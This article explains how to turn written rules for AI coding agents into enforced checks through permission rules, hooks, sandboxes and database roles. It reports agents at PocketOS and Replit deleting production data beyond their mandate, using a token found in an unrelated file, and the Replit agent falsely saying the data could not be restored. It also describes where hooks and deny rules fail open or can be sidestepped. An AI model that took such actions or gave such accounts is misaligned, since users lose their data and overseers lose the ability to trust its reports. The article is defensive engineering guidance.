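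A check on shell commands might have missed the request. Cursor can run a hook before a shell command, so a hook could have inspected the curl command. But to catch the request, the hook would have needed a pattern for Railway's API address or for the operation's name, "volumeDelete". A hook that matched only the usual dangerous commands, such as one that deletes files or drops a database table, would have missed it. If the agent had put the same request in a script, the hook might have received only the command that started the script. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS used hooks or whether Cursor was set to run commands without approval.

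A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume, but PocketOS may have needed the token to manage production domains. Crane wants tokens to be limited by operation as well as environment, so that a token for managing domains can't delete storage. He also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, which rules out a prompt to type "DELETE".

Crane concludes that enforcement has to be in the service the agent calls. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) also argues for changing the tools, and promotes a new version of Prisma's database software that has no reset command. Both have an interest in where the blame falls, since Crane was an angry customer who had contacted lawyers and Madden was writing on the blog of the company that makes the software. Still, the deletion happened because the agent had a powerful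 token and the API carried out its request immediately. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, called the poorly supervised agent "only one ingredient".

The case can't show how often this happens. Nobody knows how many agents have run into a credential mismatch and asked for help, because news outlets don't report those sessions.

### Replit's code freeze

A similar deletion had happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the production database. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. He hadn't realized that the app used the same database for development and live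 data.

The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it. The Stack (2025) quoted a description of Replit's rollback feature as including database changes. His recovery of the data showed that an important part of the agent's account of its own accident was false, which is another reason to be careful with the PocketOS confession.

Replit responded by separating the two databases. Its documentation now describes agent sessions that connect to the development database, so the protection no longer depends on the agent obeying a warning. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, although SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a code freeze.

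### The case for leaving rules in text

The simplest objection to building enforced checks is that models are improving. In the study of contribution rules, GPT-5.3-Codex rarely ran the required checks, whereas GPT-5.5 usually ran them without being asked. A team that had built a hook to enforce that rule might no longer need it.

Better models don't make written instructions sufficient for rules that are dangerous to break, however. Crane was paying for what he called Anthropic's flagship model, and even the newer Opus 5 sometimes missed the one-line instruction in the wording experiment. Agents may also do more work as they improve. If the violation rate falls to a tenth while the agent does ten times as much work, the expected number of violations stays the same.

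Another objection is that breaking most rules does little harm, while every check takes time to build and maintain. To compare the two, a developer can estimate the yearly harm from violations by multiplying the number of times the rule applies in a year by the violation rate and the harm from one violation. A check is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes, including the time people lose when it blocks something they would have accepted.

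Suppose the shop's agent installs 50 packages a year, breaks the rule by using npm for 10% of them, and each mistake takes ten minutes to fix. The fixes take 50 minutes a year, so a hook that takes an hour to write won't save that much time in the first year. Now suppose 200 tasks a year could affect production data, the agent wrongly deletes some of that data in 0.1% of them, and each recovery takes 400 hours. The expected recovery time is 80 hours a year. Even if the violation rate were ten times lower, it would be eight hours, enough to justify an afternoon spent restricting the agent's access.

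These numbers are invented, and the average of 80 hours a year obscures the main danger, which is that the shop could lose nothing for several years and then lose so many orders that it had to close.

The work of maintaining checks is also easy to underestimate. A list of forbidden commands goes out of date when a team starts using a new service, and someone may switch off a hook that keeps blocking harmless edits. Checks can also have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its restrictions. Cursor markets that mode as read-only until the user approves a plan.

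### What would one violation cost?

The shop's owner can start sorting the five rules by asking how much damage a single violation could do. The answer should account for the worst damage the agent could do to anything it could plausibly reach. At PocketOS, the same request would have been a nuisance if the volume had contained only test data.

Deleting production data without approval could erase the shop's order history and perhaps ruin the business, so enforcing the rule against it shouldn't depend on the model. The owner can make a deletion less likely by restricting the agent's access, and can reduce the damage by keeping separate backups. A service that delays deletions also helps, but only if someone notices in time.

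**Writing customer data to logs** is also too harmful for developers to rely on the model alone to prevent it. One bad line of code can record the details of every customer who places an order until someone finds it, which may take months because the shop keeps working normally. Deleting the logs doesn't undo the exposure if people have already read or copied them. The harm depends on the data, since exposing a card number is much more serious than exposing a first name.

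The first time an agent imports database code into the interface, a developer can move the code in a few minutes. If nobody notices, the fix takes more work, because agents copy existing patterns and the bad import becomes an example for the next page. The owner can tolerate one violation but should find it before agents repeat it many times.

An unnecessary abstraction wastes a reviewer's time, or makes later changes harder if the reviewer approves it. The owner can leave the rule against unnecessary abstractions in the instruction file and accept that the agent will sometimes break it.

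If an agent uses npm instead of pnpm, the cleanup usually takes a few minutes. That alone doesn't justify moving the rule out of the instruction file, but the owner may still move it because code can easily check it.

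## Deciding whether code can check a rule

The cost of a violation shows which rules deserve a check, but not whether anyone can build one. Four questions answer that for most rules:

1. Can the check see the information the rule turns on?
2. Does the rule have a yes-or-no answer?
3. Does the violation become visible while someone can still stop it?
4. How many legitimate actions would the check refuse?

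A rule that fails a question isn't always lost, because a developer can often rewrite it as a narrower rule that passes.

The questions overlap with a rubric that Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes for company policies on AI agents. Koch applies it to a hypothetical purchasing agent. A rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval does well on the rubric because the threshold is exact and the amount is known before the agent places the order. Koch leaves the rule that supplier rankings should stay fair and contestable to audits and human review because it does badly. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and leaves testing them on real systems to later work.

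### Can the check see what the rule turns on?

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends a hook the session ID, the path to the conversation transcript, the working directory, the permission mode and the event name. Before a tool call, the hook also receives the tool's input, such as the text of a shell command or the path of a file the agent wants to edit. A hook is a program, so it can look up more, for example by reading the transcript or using Git to find the active branch, while a permission rule can only compare the tool call with a pattern.

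The shop's rule on deleting production data depends on whether the command deletes anything, whether the database is the live one, and whether the owner has approved. A check can't determine any of these from a command that starts a script called "cleanup". The owner can help it identify the live database by giving that database its own address and account.

Code can enforce a rule that requires the owner's approval, even though a hook can't detect that the owner agreed to a deletion over the phone. A permission rule can send the command to the owner to approve before it runs.

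Before writing a check, a developer can list the facts a new colleague would need to apply the rule, and note where a program could read each one. A check can't use a fact that someone knows but hasn't written down.

### Does the rule have a yes-or-no answer?

If two experienced developers would disagree about which changes break a rule, code can only enforce one of their readings. An example in *ContextCov* (2026), which generates checks from instruction files, is a rule against using "another component's storage keys". A list of imports isn't enough to check this rule, which also requires identifying the storage keys and which component owns each one.

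Many rules about imports are also too vague for code to check, although they look much more mechanical. The team may know what "the interface" refers to, but a program needs a list of folders. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, searched the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects and found 357 sentences that restrict what one part of a program may import. They could check only 176 against the code. A language model matched the names in each sentence to folders and marked a rule as uncheckable if the match was unclear. Ghimire then reviewed every rule that the model had structured.

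Translating the sentence can also change its meaning. The 176 sentences produced 184 rules, and the import checker flagged 51 of them as already broken when they were written. Human review confirmed 33 of these violations. In 15 of the other 18 cases, the structured version didn't match the sentence or left out an exception that the developers had stated. The checker also missed violations in 5 of a sample of 40 rules that it had passed.

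In most of the 33 confirmed cases (18% of the rules), the offending code was older than the instruction file, so nobody had disobeyed it. One file prohibited importing an interface library because the team was removing it, but the code still contained 132 such imports. A check that enforced this rule literally would reject the existing project. The team presumably meant "add no new imports of this library". That rule also has a yes-or-no answer, but checking it requires comparing the code before and after the change.

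### Does the violation show while someone can still stop it?

A check is useful only if it runs before the harm happens. A forbidden import does no harm until the change is merged, so a check can catch it any time before then. A deletion does harm immediately, so the check has to run before the deletion does.

Some rules never give a check a moment to act. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can only halt it. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derives three conditions from this:

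- The monitor must be able to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If a partial run breaks the rule, every continuation must break it too. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. Formally, if a run breaks a safety property, there is a step *i* such that every run with the same first *i* steps breaks it too. For "never use npm", *i* is the step where the agent first runs npm.

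A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. The rule "the agent runs the tests" is a liveness property if it sets no deadline. However long the agent has gone without testing, it could still run the tests next, so the steps taken so far never prove a violation. Halting the agent can't enforce the rule either, because the tests would then never run.

A deadline turns the second kind of rule into the first. Schneider's example concerns access to a shared resource. "Nobody is denied access forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a set limit" is, because the violation is complete once the limit has passed. In the shop, "run the tests" can become "tests must have passed before the agent stops". The bad thing is now a specific event, and a hook can prevent it by remembering one fact:

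- When the agent edits a file, the hook records the code as untested.
- When the tests pass, it records the code as tested.
- If the agent tries to stop while the code is untested, the hook sends it back to work.

A monitor can enforce a deadline only if it can stop the deadline from arriving. Schneider points out that a limit in seconds is a safety property that halting a program can't enforce, because the clock keeps running. A limit in program steps is enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps. A hook can't enforce "Run the tests within ten minutes of an edit" because it has no action to refuse when the ten minutes are up. It can enforce "Run the tests before making an eleventh edit" by refusing the eleventh edit until the tests have run.

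The version with a deadline also guarantees less. Schneider describes a rule under which a seller who has taken payment may do nothing except deliver the service. The seller can still follow this rule by doing nothing at all. Similarly, the hook can stop the agent from finishing with untested code, but it can't make the tests pass. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the hook that runs at the end of the agent's work doesn't run if the owner interrupts the agent. The untested changes then stay on the disk, and a later check has to find them.

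Hooks can change a command as well as halt it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that this doesn't remove the limit on a check that must decide before each irreversible action. Ray's example is the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". The check can't recall a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment would also reject runs in which a confirmation would have followed. A mechanism that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule.

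Version control lets an agent's code edits wait on a branch until every check has passed. Databases usually have no such holding area, although the 48-hour delay that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion works similarly.

All of this assumes that the monitor can observe every relevant step. A ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the check covers every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. For the shop, "delete" would have to include both database commands and web requests to the hosting company, since PocketOS lost its data through such a request.

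### How many legitimate actions would it refuse?

If an agent takes 300 legitimate actions in a session and a check wrongly refuses 1% of them, the session will have three false blocks on average. If the mistakes are independent, only about 5% of sessions would have none (0.99^300). To average no more than one false block in ten sessions, the check could wrongly refuse at most one legitimate action in 3,000.

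Violations are usually much rarer than legitimate actions, which makes a check's refusals hard to trust. If a check wrongly refuses three legitimate actions in a session and correctly refuses one forbidden action, three of its four refusals are wrong. An owner who has to review them will soon stop reading carefully or switch the check off.

Fixed code makes the same mistake every time, so treating mistakes as independent suits it less well than it suits a model-judged check. A sample hook in Anthropic's reference denies any command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. In Anthropic's walkthrough, the blocked command would have deleted a temporary build folder. The problem would recur at every build for an agent that clears this folder first, but wouldn't affect an agent that never clears it. Another Anthropic sample refuses edits to any file with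 ".env" in its path, to protect a file that often holds passwords. It would also refuse edits to ".env.example", which normally contains only placeholders.

A developer can easily find a check's repeated mistakes before turning it on by running it on commands from earlier sessions and reading the list of what it would have refused. A clean result for one session doesn't prove much about commands the session didn't include. If 300 legitimate actions produce no false blocks, the true false-block rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the same 95% bound as before.

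A developer can nearly always reduce false blocks by letting more violations through, or catch more violations by accepting more false blocks. A check that refuses everything, for example, never misses a violation. Ray shows that for a given amount of information about each action, every miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, which no way of combining or tuning judges can beat. Better information can lower that rate, so telling the hook which database a command will reach may help more than spending another week refining its pattern.

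Ray's result holds only if blocking an action doesn't change what the agent does next, and with a coding agent it often does. An agent whose command is refused may try several variants of it, so rates measured on recorded sessions may not match those in live use. Published rates are also hard to compare. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its monitor had false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on harmless work in two coding benchmarks, apparently counting whole runs rather than single actions.

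### The five rules under the four questions

| Rule | Can the check see it? | Yes-or-no answer? | Visible in time? | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use pnpm, never npm | Yes, unless a script runs npm | Yes | Yes, before the command runs | Few, if the check reads the program's name |
| No database imports in interface code | Yes, in the file | Yes, once the owner lists the folders | Yes, until the merge | Few, once the owner lists the exceptions |
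| No deleting production data without approval | Often not, from the command alone | Yes, once "production" means a named database | Only before the command runs | Many, if every database command needs approval |
| No customer data in logs | Partly, because some values appear only when the program runs | For a card number, yes; for free text, often not | Partly, before the code goes live | Depends on how strict the rule is |
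| No unneeded abstractions | The code, yes; the need, no | No | Yes, until the merge | Many, with any simple count |

Code can easily check the npm rule, but the check should look at which program the command starts. Otherwise it would block a harmless search for the word "npm" in the shop's documentation.

Code can check the import rule correctly once the shop's owner has settled a few details. Ghimire and Damian, for example, ignored imports in test files because developers usually mean such rules for the code that customers run. They also ignored imports that only describe the form of data. The owner might decide differently on either point.

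Code can't reliably check the rule on production data as written, because the command often doesn't show what it will delete. The owner can replace it with an access rule that the database enforces: the agent's account can't delete anything in the live database. The new rule is stricter because it blocks even approved deletions, which the owner will have to do by hand. In a small shop, that may happen a few times a year.

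In Schneider's theory, one general option is to have the check enforce a stricter rule. This also enforces the original rule, but it refuses some acceptable actions.

The logging rule needs the same treatment for a deeper reason. Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a ban on information flowing from one place to another, because whether information flowed depends on runs that didn't happen. Suppose the shop logs "voucher refused" next to an order number. The line contains no customer data, but it reveals something about the customer because a different customer would have produced a different line. The shop's rule bans only writing the data itself, but the owner may still prefer a stricter version that code can check, such as one that lets log messages contain only an order number and the name of an event. That would also keep out harmless details such as a product's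 name, which a developer may want when looking for a bug.

This kind of rewriting doesn't work for the rule on abstractions. A check could reject any new function that the program calls from only one place, but developers often write such functions to make long code readable. The check would give a clear yes-or-no answer, but it would enforce a different rule from the one the owner intended.

### How many real rules have a built-in control

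For some rules, the agent already has a suitable setting, so the developer doesn't have to build anything. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) measured how often this is true of security rules in CLAUDE.md files. Yan searched GitHub in August 2026 and kept 481 public repositories whose files were mainly in English and at least 500 characters long. A program split the files into lines or sentences and picked out 4,661 candidates containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not".

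A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then labeled each segment as a security rule if ignoring it could cause a security or privacy harm. For each security rule, it also judged whether Claude Code had a documented built-in control that could apply the same rule. It labeled 870 segments as security rules and judged that 144 of them, or 16.6%, had a matching control.

A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule: the action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and who has to approve it. A control that would also block many safe actions didn't count. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match because a permission rule can deny exactly that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, since the built-in controls can compare commands and file paths with a pattern but don't read what a commit contains.

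Yan counted a control as built-in if a developer can configure it without writing code, as with permission rules, permission modes and the sandbox. Yan excluded hooks because a hook that runs a script needs someone to write the script or supply another tool, and a hook that calls a model relies on the model's judgment instead of a fixed rule.

Two security practitioners separately labeled a sample of 180 segments without seeing the model's answers. The resulting estimates depend on how completely a control has to cover the rule:

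| Standard | Share of security rules with a match | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, all 870 segments | 16.6% | 12.5–21.4% |
| One practitioner, looser reading | 14.3% | 7.6–23.4% |
| Both practitioners, strict reading, disagreements settled | 4.4% | 2.6–6.7% |

Yan treats 4.4% as the main result and gives the range as about 4 to 16%. The strict figure is so much lower partly because only 35% of the model's matches were correct, leaving about 50 of the 144. The model also missed about a third of the security rules among the candidates. Correcting for both kinds of error in identifying security rules raises their number from 870 to about 1,160, which lowers the share further.

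Many of the rejected matches covered a command but not its condition, as with an instruction to run "npm publish" only when releasing a new version. A permission rule can deny that command or require approval every time, but it can't detect whether a release is under way. The practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 segments that both considered security rules, so two people can at least apply the strict standard consistently.

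One practitioner read 50 complete files and found 95 security rules. The search by rule words had found 63 of them (66.3%). It missed rules that developers had written as plain statements, spread over several lines or expressed in other words. Nobody knows whether the missed rules have matching controls as often as the rules it found, so the 4 to 16% applies only to the kind of rule the search could find.

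The repositories aren't a random sample either. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance, and 58% of the repositories had no stars, the site's usual sign of interest from other users. Yan also ran the same model on a second collection of 701 files, and it labeled 25.1% of the security rules as having a match. No one checked those labels by hand, and the model's record on the first collection suggests the true figure is much lower.

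Code can check some of the other 84 to 96% of rules too. Yan's examples of rules without a match include a ban on the JavaScript function eval(), which runs text as code. A linter can easily find direct calls to it. Another example says that one service must never use another's database layer, which is close to the shop's import rule. Both count as unmatched only because Claude Code has no ready-made setting for them. Fixed code alone scored only 13.3% of *Harness-IF* verdicts, but that share reflects how Huang and colleagues chose to score their benchmark, not the most that code could check.

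Yan also had the model give a reason for each of the 726 security rules that it had left without a match:

- **Extra code needed** (446 rules). The information is available and the answer is clear, but someone has to write or install a hook, scanner or other check.
- **Judgment needed** (181 rules). Applying the rule takes an open-ended decision that no fixed check can make.
- **Missing context** (99 rules). The control can't get information that the rule needs, such as whether someone approved the action.

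The reasons correspond closely to the first two of the four questions, and they suggest that code could check about 61% of the unmatched rules. But nobody validated these labels, and Yan warns against using them to estimate how much of the gap code could close. Most of the matches reported by the same model were wrong, so it may also have overestimated what a script can do.

A rule's wording doesn't reliably show which group it belongs in. The model found a matching control for 23% of the rules whose first rule word was "never" and for 7% of those with "must", but the uncertainty ranges for the common rule words overlapped. The file also doesn't show developers which of its sentences have a matching permission rule. Yan suggests that the agent should display this next to each rule. Until it does, a team can add the notes itself, as long as someone updates them when the settings change.

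## Blocking an action before it runs

Two of the shop's rules, the npm rule and the rule on production data, need a check before the agent acts. An early check lets the agent switch to pnpm before it has changed anything, and a later check would be too late to protect production data. Permission rules and hooks can refuse a proposed action, while sandboxes and narrow credentials limit what the action can do once it is running.

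### Permission rules

In Claude Code, a permission rule consists of a tool's name and, usually, a pattern in parentheses. The tool that runs shell commands is called Bash, so the shop can refuse npm commands with a few lines in its settings file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(npm *)"]
  }
}
```

The asterisk stands for any text. The rest of the pattern has to match the command from its first character, so pnpm commands aren't blocked. The space before the asterisk also affects what matches. In Anthropic's example, "Bash(ls *)" matches the command that lists files, while "Bash(ls*)" also matches an unrelated program called lsof.

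Agents often chain several commands on one line, as in "cd web && npm install". Claude Code splits such a line and checks each part. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it, but the line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. If the shop's owner denied "Bash(npm *)" and allowed "Bash(npm --version)", Claude Code would still refuse to run "npm --version".

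Rules about files are more flexible. One of Anthropic's sample settings files blocks the agent from reading any file that matches ".env.*". A later pattern that starts with an exclamation mark could exempt ".env.example", as long as both patterns come from the same settings source.

A Bash rule compares text, and different commands can start the same program. Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A deny rule is good enough for an agent that types npm out of habit, but not against planted instructions or for a command that could destroy the shop's orders.

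### Settings the user can't override

Claude Code reads settings from four files, and an organization can also deliver settings from Anthropic's web console. A deny rule from any of these sources overrides an allow rule from any other, so a developer's personal settings can't allow an action that the project denies. Managed settings, which an administrator deploys, take precedence over everything else, including command-line options. They can make Claude Code ignore permission rules from all other settings files and can disable the mode that skips permission prompts.

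Anthropic documents an exception for mods, which are plugins that run JavaScript inside Claude Code. If a machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule or hook has blocked. The owner of a small shop may well be in that position, and so has reason to choose mods carefully.

Codex has similar controls. *Policy-as-Code for Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) shows rules that compare a command word by word, so a rule for "npm" can't accidentally match "pnpm". Each rule can forbid the command or prompt the user, and can include a justification. Requirements that a company sets in the cloud override those in a Mac's managed preferences, which override those in a file on the machine.

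### A hook for the npm rule

An agent that is denied an action may not learn what to do instead. When Freitag denied access to a password file and asked Claude Code to read it, Claude Code received only a permission-denied error. A hook can add a reason to the denial.

Configuring one takes three choices: the event that triggers the hook, a matcher that narrows it to certain tools, and the handler to run. For the npm rule, the event is PreToolUse, which fires after the model has written a tool call and before the harness carries it out:

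```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Bash",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "node",
            "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/use-pnpm.cjs"]
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The handler is a short script in JavaScript, which the shop already uses:

```js
const input = JSON.parse(require("fs").readFileSync(0, "utf8"));

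const programs = input.tool_input.command
  .split(/[;&|\n]+/)
  .map(part => part.trim().split(/\s+/)[0]);

if (programs.includes("npm")) {
  console.error("This project uses pnpm. Run the pnpm equivalent.");
  process.exit(2);
}
```

The script reads the tool call, splits the command line into its separate commands and takes the first word of each, which is normally the program's name. If one of those words is "npm", the script prints a reason and exits with code 2, which Claude Code treats as a refusal when it comes from this kind of hook.

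Suppose the agent is building gift cards and wants a library that generates card numbers:

1. The model requests the Bash tool with the command "npm install nanoid".
2. The harness fires the PreToolUse event. The tool's name matches "Bash", so the harness starts the script and sends it the tool call as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Without the fields that the script ignores, the input looks like this:

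   ```json
   {
     "tool_name": "Bash",
     "tool_input": { "command": "npm install nanoid" }
   }
   ```

3. The script finds "npm", prints its message and exits with code 2.
4. The harness never starts npm. It gives the model the script's message as the tool's error, prefixed with the names of the event, the tool and the hook's command.
5. The model now has the failed request and the reason in its context. Its likely next request is "pnpm add nanoid".
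6. The script runs again, finds nothing and exits with code 0. The harness then applies its usual permission rules, which may still prompt the owner, because a hook that raises no objection hasn't approved anything.

A hook can also exit with code 0 and print its decision as JSON. It can deny the call, allow it, ask the user, or defer it. Deferring pauses a non-interactive session until another program supplies an answer. If several hooks disagree, a denial overrides the other decisions. A hook's approval can't override a deny rule.

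The script splits the line at every semicolon, even inside quotation marks, so it would wrongly refuse a commit with the message "Update docs; npm is gone". The owner could let Claude Code do the matching by adding an "if" condition with the pattern "Bash(npm *)" to the handler. But when Claude Code can't determine which commands a line runs, it starts the hook anyway, so the script would still have to examine the command.

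Anthropic calls that condition best-effort and recommends permission rules over hooks for a hard denial. The shop can use both. A hook that exits with code 2 stops the call before Claude Code evaluates the permission rules, so the agent normally gets the hook's helpful message. If the hook breaks, the deny rule still blocks the call.

### Limits on what a command can do

A sandbox's limits apply to a command however it is worded, and to any program the command starts. For example, OpenAI states that Codex's network rules apply to scripts and subprocesses. When Codex runs on the user's computer, network access is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox typically limits Codex to the current project's folder, and a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

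OpenAI describes its own setup in a post on running Codex safely. Codex must run in a sandbox, with either read-only access or permission to write in the workspace. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

A sandbox would be a poor way to enforce the shop's npm rule, because sandboxes suit rules about what an action can reach, not which package manager it uses. Both npm and pnpm normally download packages from the same registry, so blocking that address would stop both.

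Turning on the sandbox in Claude Code can also remove prompts. By default, sandboxed commands run without a prompt even if the owner has set an ask rule for the whole Bash tool, because Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for that prompt. An ask rule for particular commands, such as "Bash(git push *)", still applies. As in Codex, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start.

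### The production database

Suppose the agent proposes running "node scripts/cleanup.js". The script deletes old orders, but the command doesn't show that. A hook could open the script and search it for deletions, but the search could miss them if the script uses a library that builds the database query as it runs. The sandbox can block the connection to the live database if that database has its own address. But if the agent needs to read live orders to investigate a bug, the owner has to allow the connection, and a rule about addresses doesn't distinguish queries that read from queries that delete.

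The database receives the actual query along with the account that sent it, so it can enforce the distinction. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the owner could create an account for the agent like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, products TO shop_agent;
```

A new account can't access existing tables until someone grants it rights such as SELECT, which allows reading. If the cleanup script connects with this account, PostgreSQL refuses the deletion with a "permission denied" error, whichever program sent it. The owner also withheld the right to change rows, because the agent could otherwise destroy the orders by overwriting them with blanks. Leaving out the customers table prevents the agent from reading names and addresses, provided the orders table doesn't contain copies of them.

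This limit fails if the agent can find a stronger credential. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token from a file unrelated to its task. The owner's database password therefore can't stay in the repository or in any setting the agent's commands can read. The same applies to tokens for the hosting company, because deleting the whole database server doesn't require rights over its tables.

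### The same hook in Codex and Copilot CLI

Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, warns that a project with an agreed set of hooks has to maintain a separate implementation for each agent. For the npm rule, most of the difference is in the configuration:

| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hook file in the project** | .claude/settings.json | .codex/hooks.json or .codex/config.toml | .github/hooks/*.json |
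| **Event before a tool call** | PreToolUse | PreToolUse | preToolUse |
| **Windows** | The matcher must also name the PowerShell tool | Optional separate command | Separate Bash and PowerShell commands |

According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, the script itself should work unchanged in Codex, which also sends the command as JSON under the same field names and treats exit code 2 as a refusal. GitHub states that Copilot CLI loads a repository's hook files automatically, whereas Codex skips a project's hook until the user has reviewed it. A new colleague at the shop could therefore use Codex without the npm hook running, and the only sign would be a warning at startup.

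Some hooks don't transfer safely between agents. In Claude Code, a hook can return "ask" to send a deletion to the owner for approval. According to the May documentation, Codex recognizes this value but doesn't support it yet, so it reports an error and continues with the tool call. The same hook would therefore let deletions through in Codex without approval.

Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, reports that Codex has since added hooks that run in the background, starting with the August release. The agent doesn't wait for these hooks, so they suit logging but can't be relied on to stop an action.

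### When the hook itself fails

A hook is a program, so it can crash, hang or go missing. Agentic Software Engineering nonetheless calls the hook at the start of a session deterministic and says that it runs reliably, and many developers would say the same of hooks in general.

A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check breaks, and fails closed if the action is refused. Most Claude Code hooks fail open unless the developer changes a setting called onFailure, which Anthropic added in version 2.1.295. For a command hook before a tool call, the outcomes are:

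| What the hook does | Default | With onFailure set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 2 | Call refused | Call refused |
| Exits with code 0 and prints nothing | Call goes on to the permission rules | Call goes on to the permission rules |
| Crashes, or exits with another code, without printing a valid decision | Call goes on to the permission rules | Call refused |
| Can't start, for example because the file is missing | Call goes on to the permission rules | Call refused |
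| Runs out of time | Call goes on to the permission rules | Call refused |
| Prints a malformed decision | Call goes on to the permission rules | Call refused |

The third row is easy to get wrong because programs usually report failure with exit code 1. A hook that exits with 1 on a violation does not block the action. Claude Code shows an error notice, but a busy user may mistake it for a harmless glitch.

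Timeouts are the strongest reason to doubt that hooks are deterministic. The default limit for most hooks is 600 seconds, and a hook that queries a slow server might finish in time one day but not the next. The same command could then have different outcomes, even though the hook runs the same code both times.

The defaults also vary. On Windows, Claude Code uses Git Bash to run Bash commands. Without Git Bash, a hook that fails before a tool call can block the call even if onFailure isn't set. A callback hook, which a developer writes into a program built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, blocks the tool call if the hook times out.

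A hook can also fail to start even when its script works. On the same Windows machines, Claude Code offers a PowerShell tool and no Bash tool, so the shop's hook, which matches only "Bash", would never run. A matcher of "Bash|PowerShell" fixes that. Hooks on tool calls also miss files that the user mentions in a prompt with an @ sign, because Claude Code inserts their contents without a tool call. Codex's hooks, which already miss some shell commands, don't intercept web searches either, according to OpenAI.

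Hooks also depend on editable files. A project's settings can switch off every hook except those an administrator manages. Claude Code normally asks for permission before the agent changes its settings folder, but Anthropic notes that the mode without permission prompts skips this request too.

The objection is right about hooks as most people set them up, but it doesn't make hooks equivalent to written rules, because a developer can find and remove the cause of most of these failures. The developer still has to choose how each check should fail. The npm hook can fail open, particularly with the deny rule as a backup, because the mistake it prevents takes only ten minutes to clean up. If it failed closed, a mistyped path would stop every shell command in the project. A hook that protects something irreplaceable should fail closed, and the owner should expect some interrupted work.

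Restricting the database account's permissions avoids the choice. PostgreSQL itself refuses the deletion because the account lacks the required permission, so there is no extra script that could crash or time out.

### Dhuri's experiment with a rules file and a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that tested a written file and an enforced block side by side. The experiment gave coding agents a 278-word instruction file and put a gate between them and a stand-in web service. The gate refused requests on a fixed list, passed on all others and recorded each decision. Dhuri, who works alone, deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in an online archive the day before the run.

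Three agents took part in this half of the experiment: Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. They faced three kinds of temptation at the web service:

- **A refused request.** The approved address turned the agent away, while the documentation described an older one marked "do not use".
- **A destructive shortcut.** The agent's own token didn't work, but a more powerful one lay in a file that the task didn't need, and the documentation described an administrator's route that destroyed data.
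- **A planted instruction.** Text in something the agent read told it to send its token to another address.

Each agent faced five versions of each temptation with no instruction file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Agents sent forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, and the gate blocked all of them. Three of those runs had no instruction file and two had the rules file. In the 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7, and the service refused them in 3 of those 7.

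Because of an error in Dhuri's run script, the difference between 5 in 90 and 7 in 45 can't be attributed to the gate or the rules file. Dhuri had planned to test two conditions, no file and the rules file, each with and without the gate, but the script ran them only with the gate. The experiment therefore didn't measure how often agents in these conditions would have got through without the gate, and it can't show whether the rules file changes what agents do at these boundaries. The ungated runs also came later, and an agent that has just encountered a gate is in a different situation from one that hasn't.

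The gate's perfect record isn't much of a finding either, since Dhuri wrote its list knowing which requests to forbid. The low number of attempts is more informative. Claude Code and Codex made none in 60 gated runs, though their true rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the 95% bound used for earlier results. OpenCode made all five attempts, as well as six of the seven requests in the ungated runs. There were only 15 runs for each combination of file and temptation, too few under Dhuri's own criteria for a verdict on any of the boundary hypotheses.

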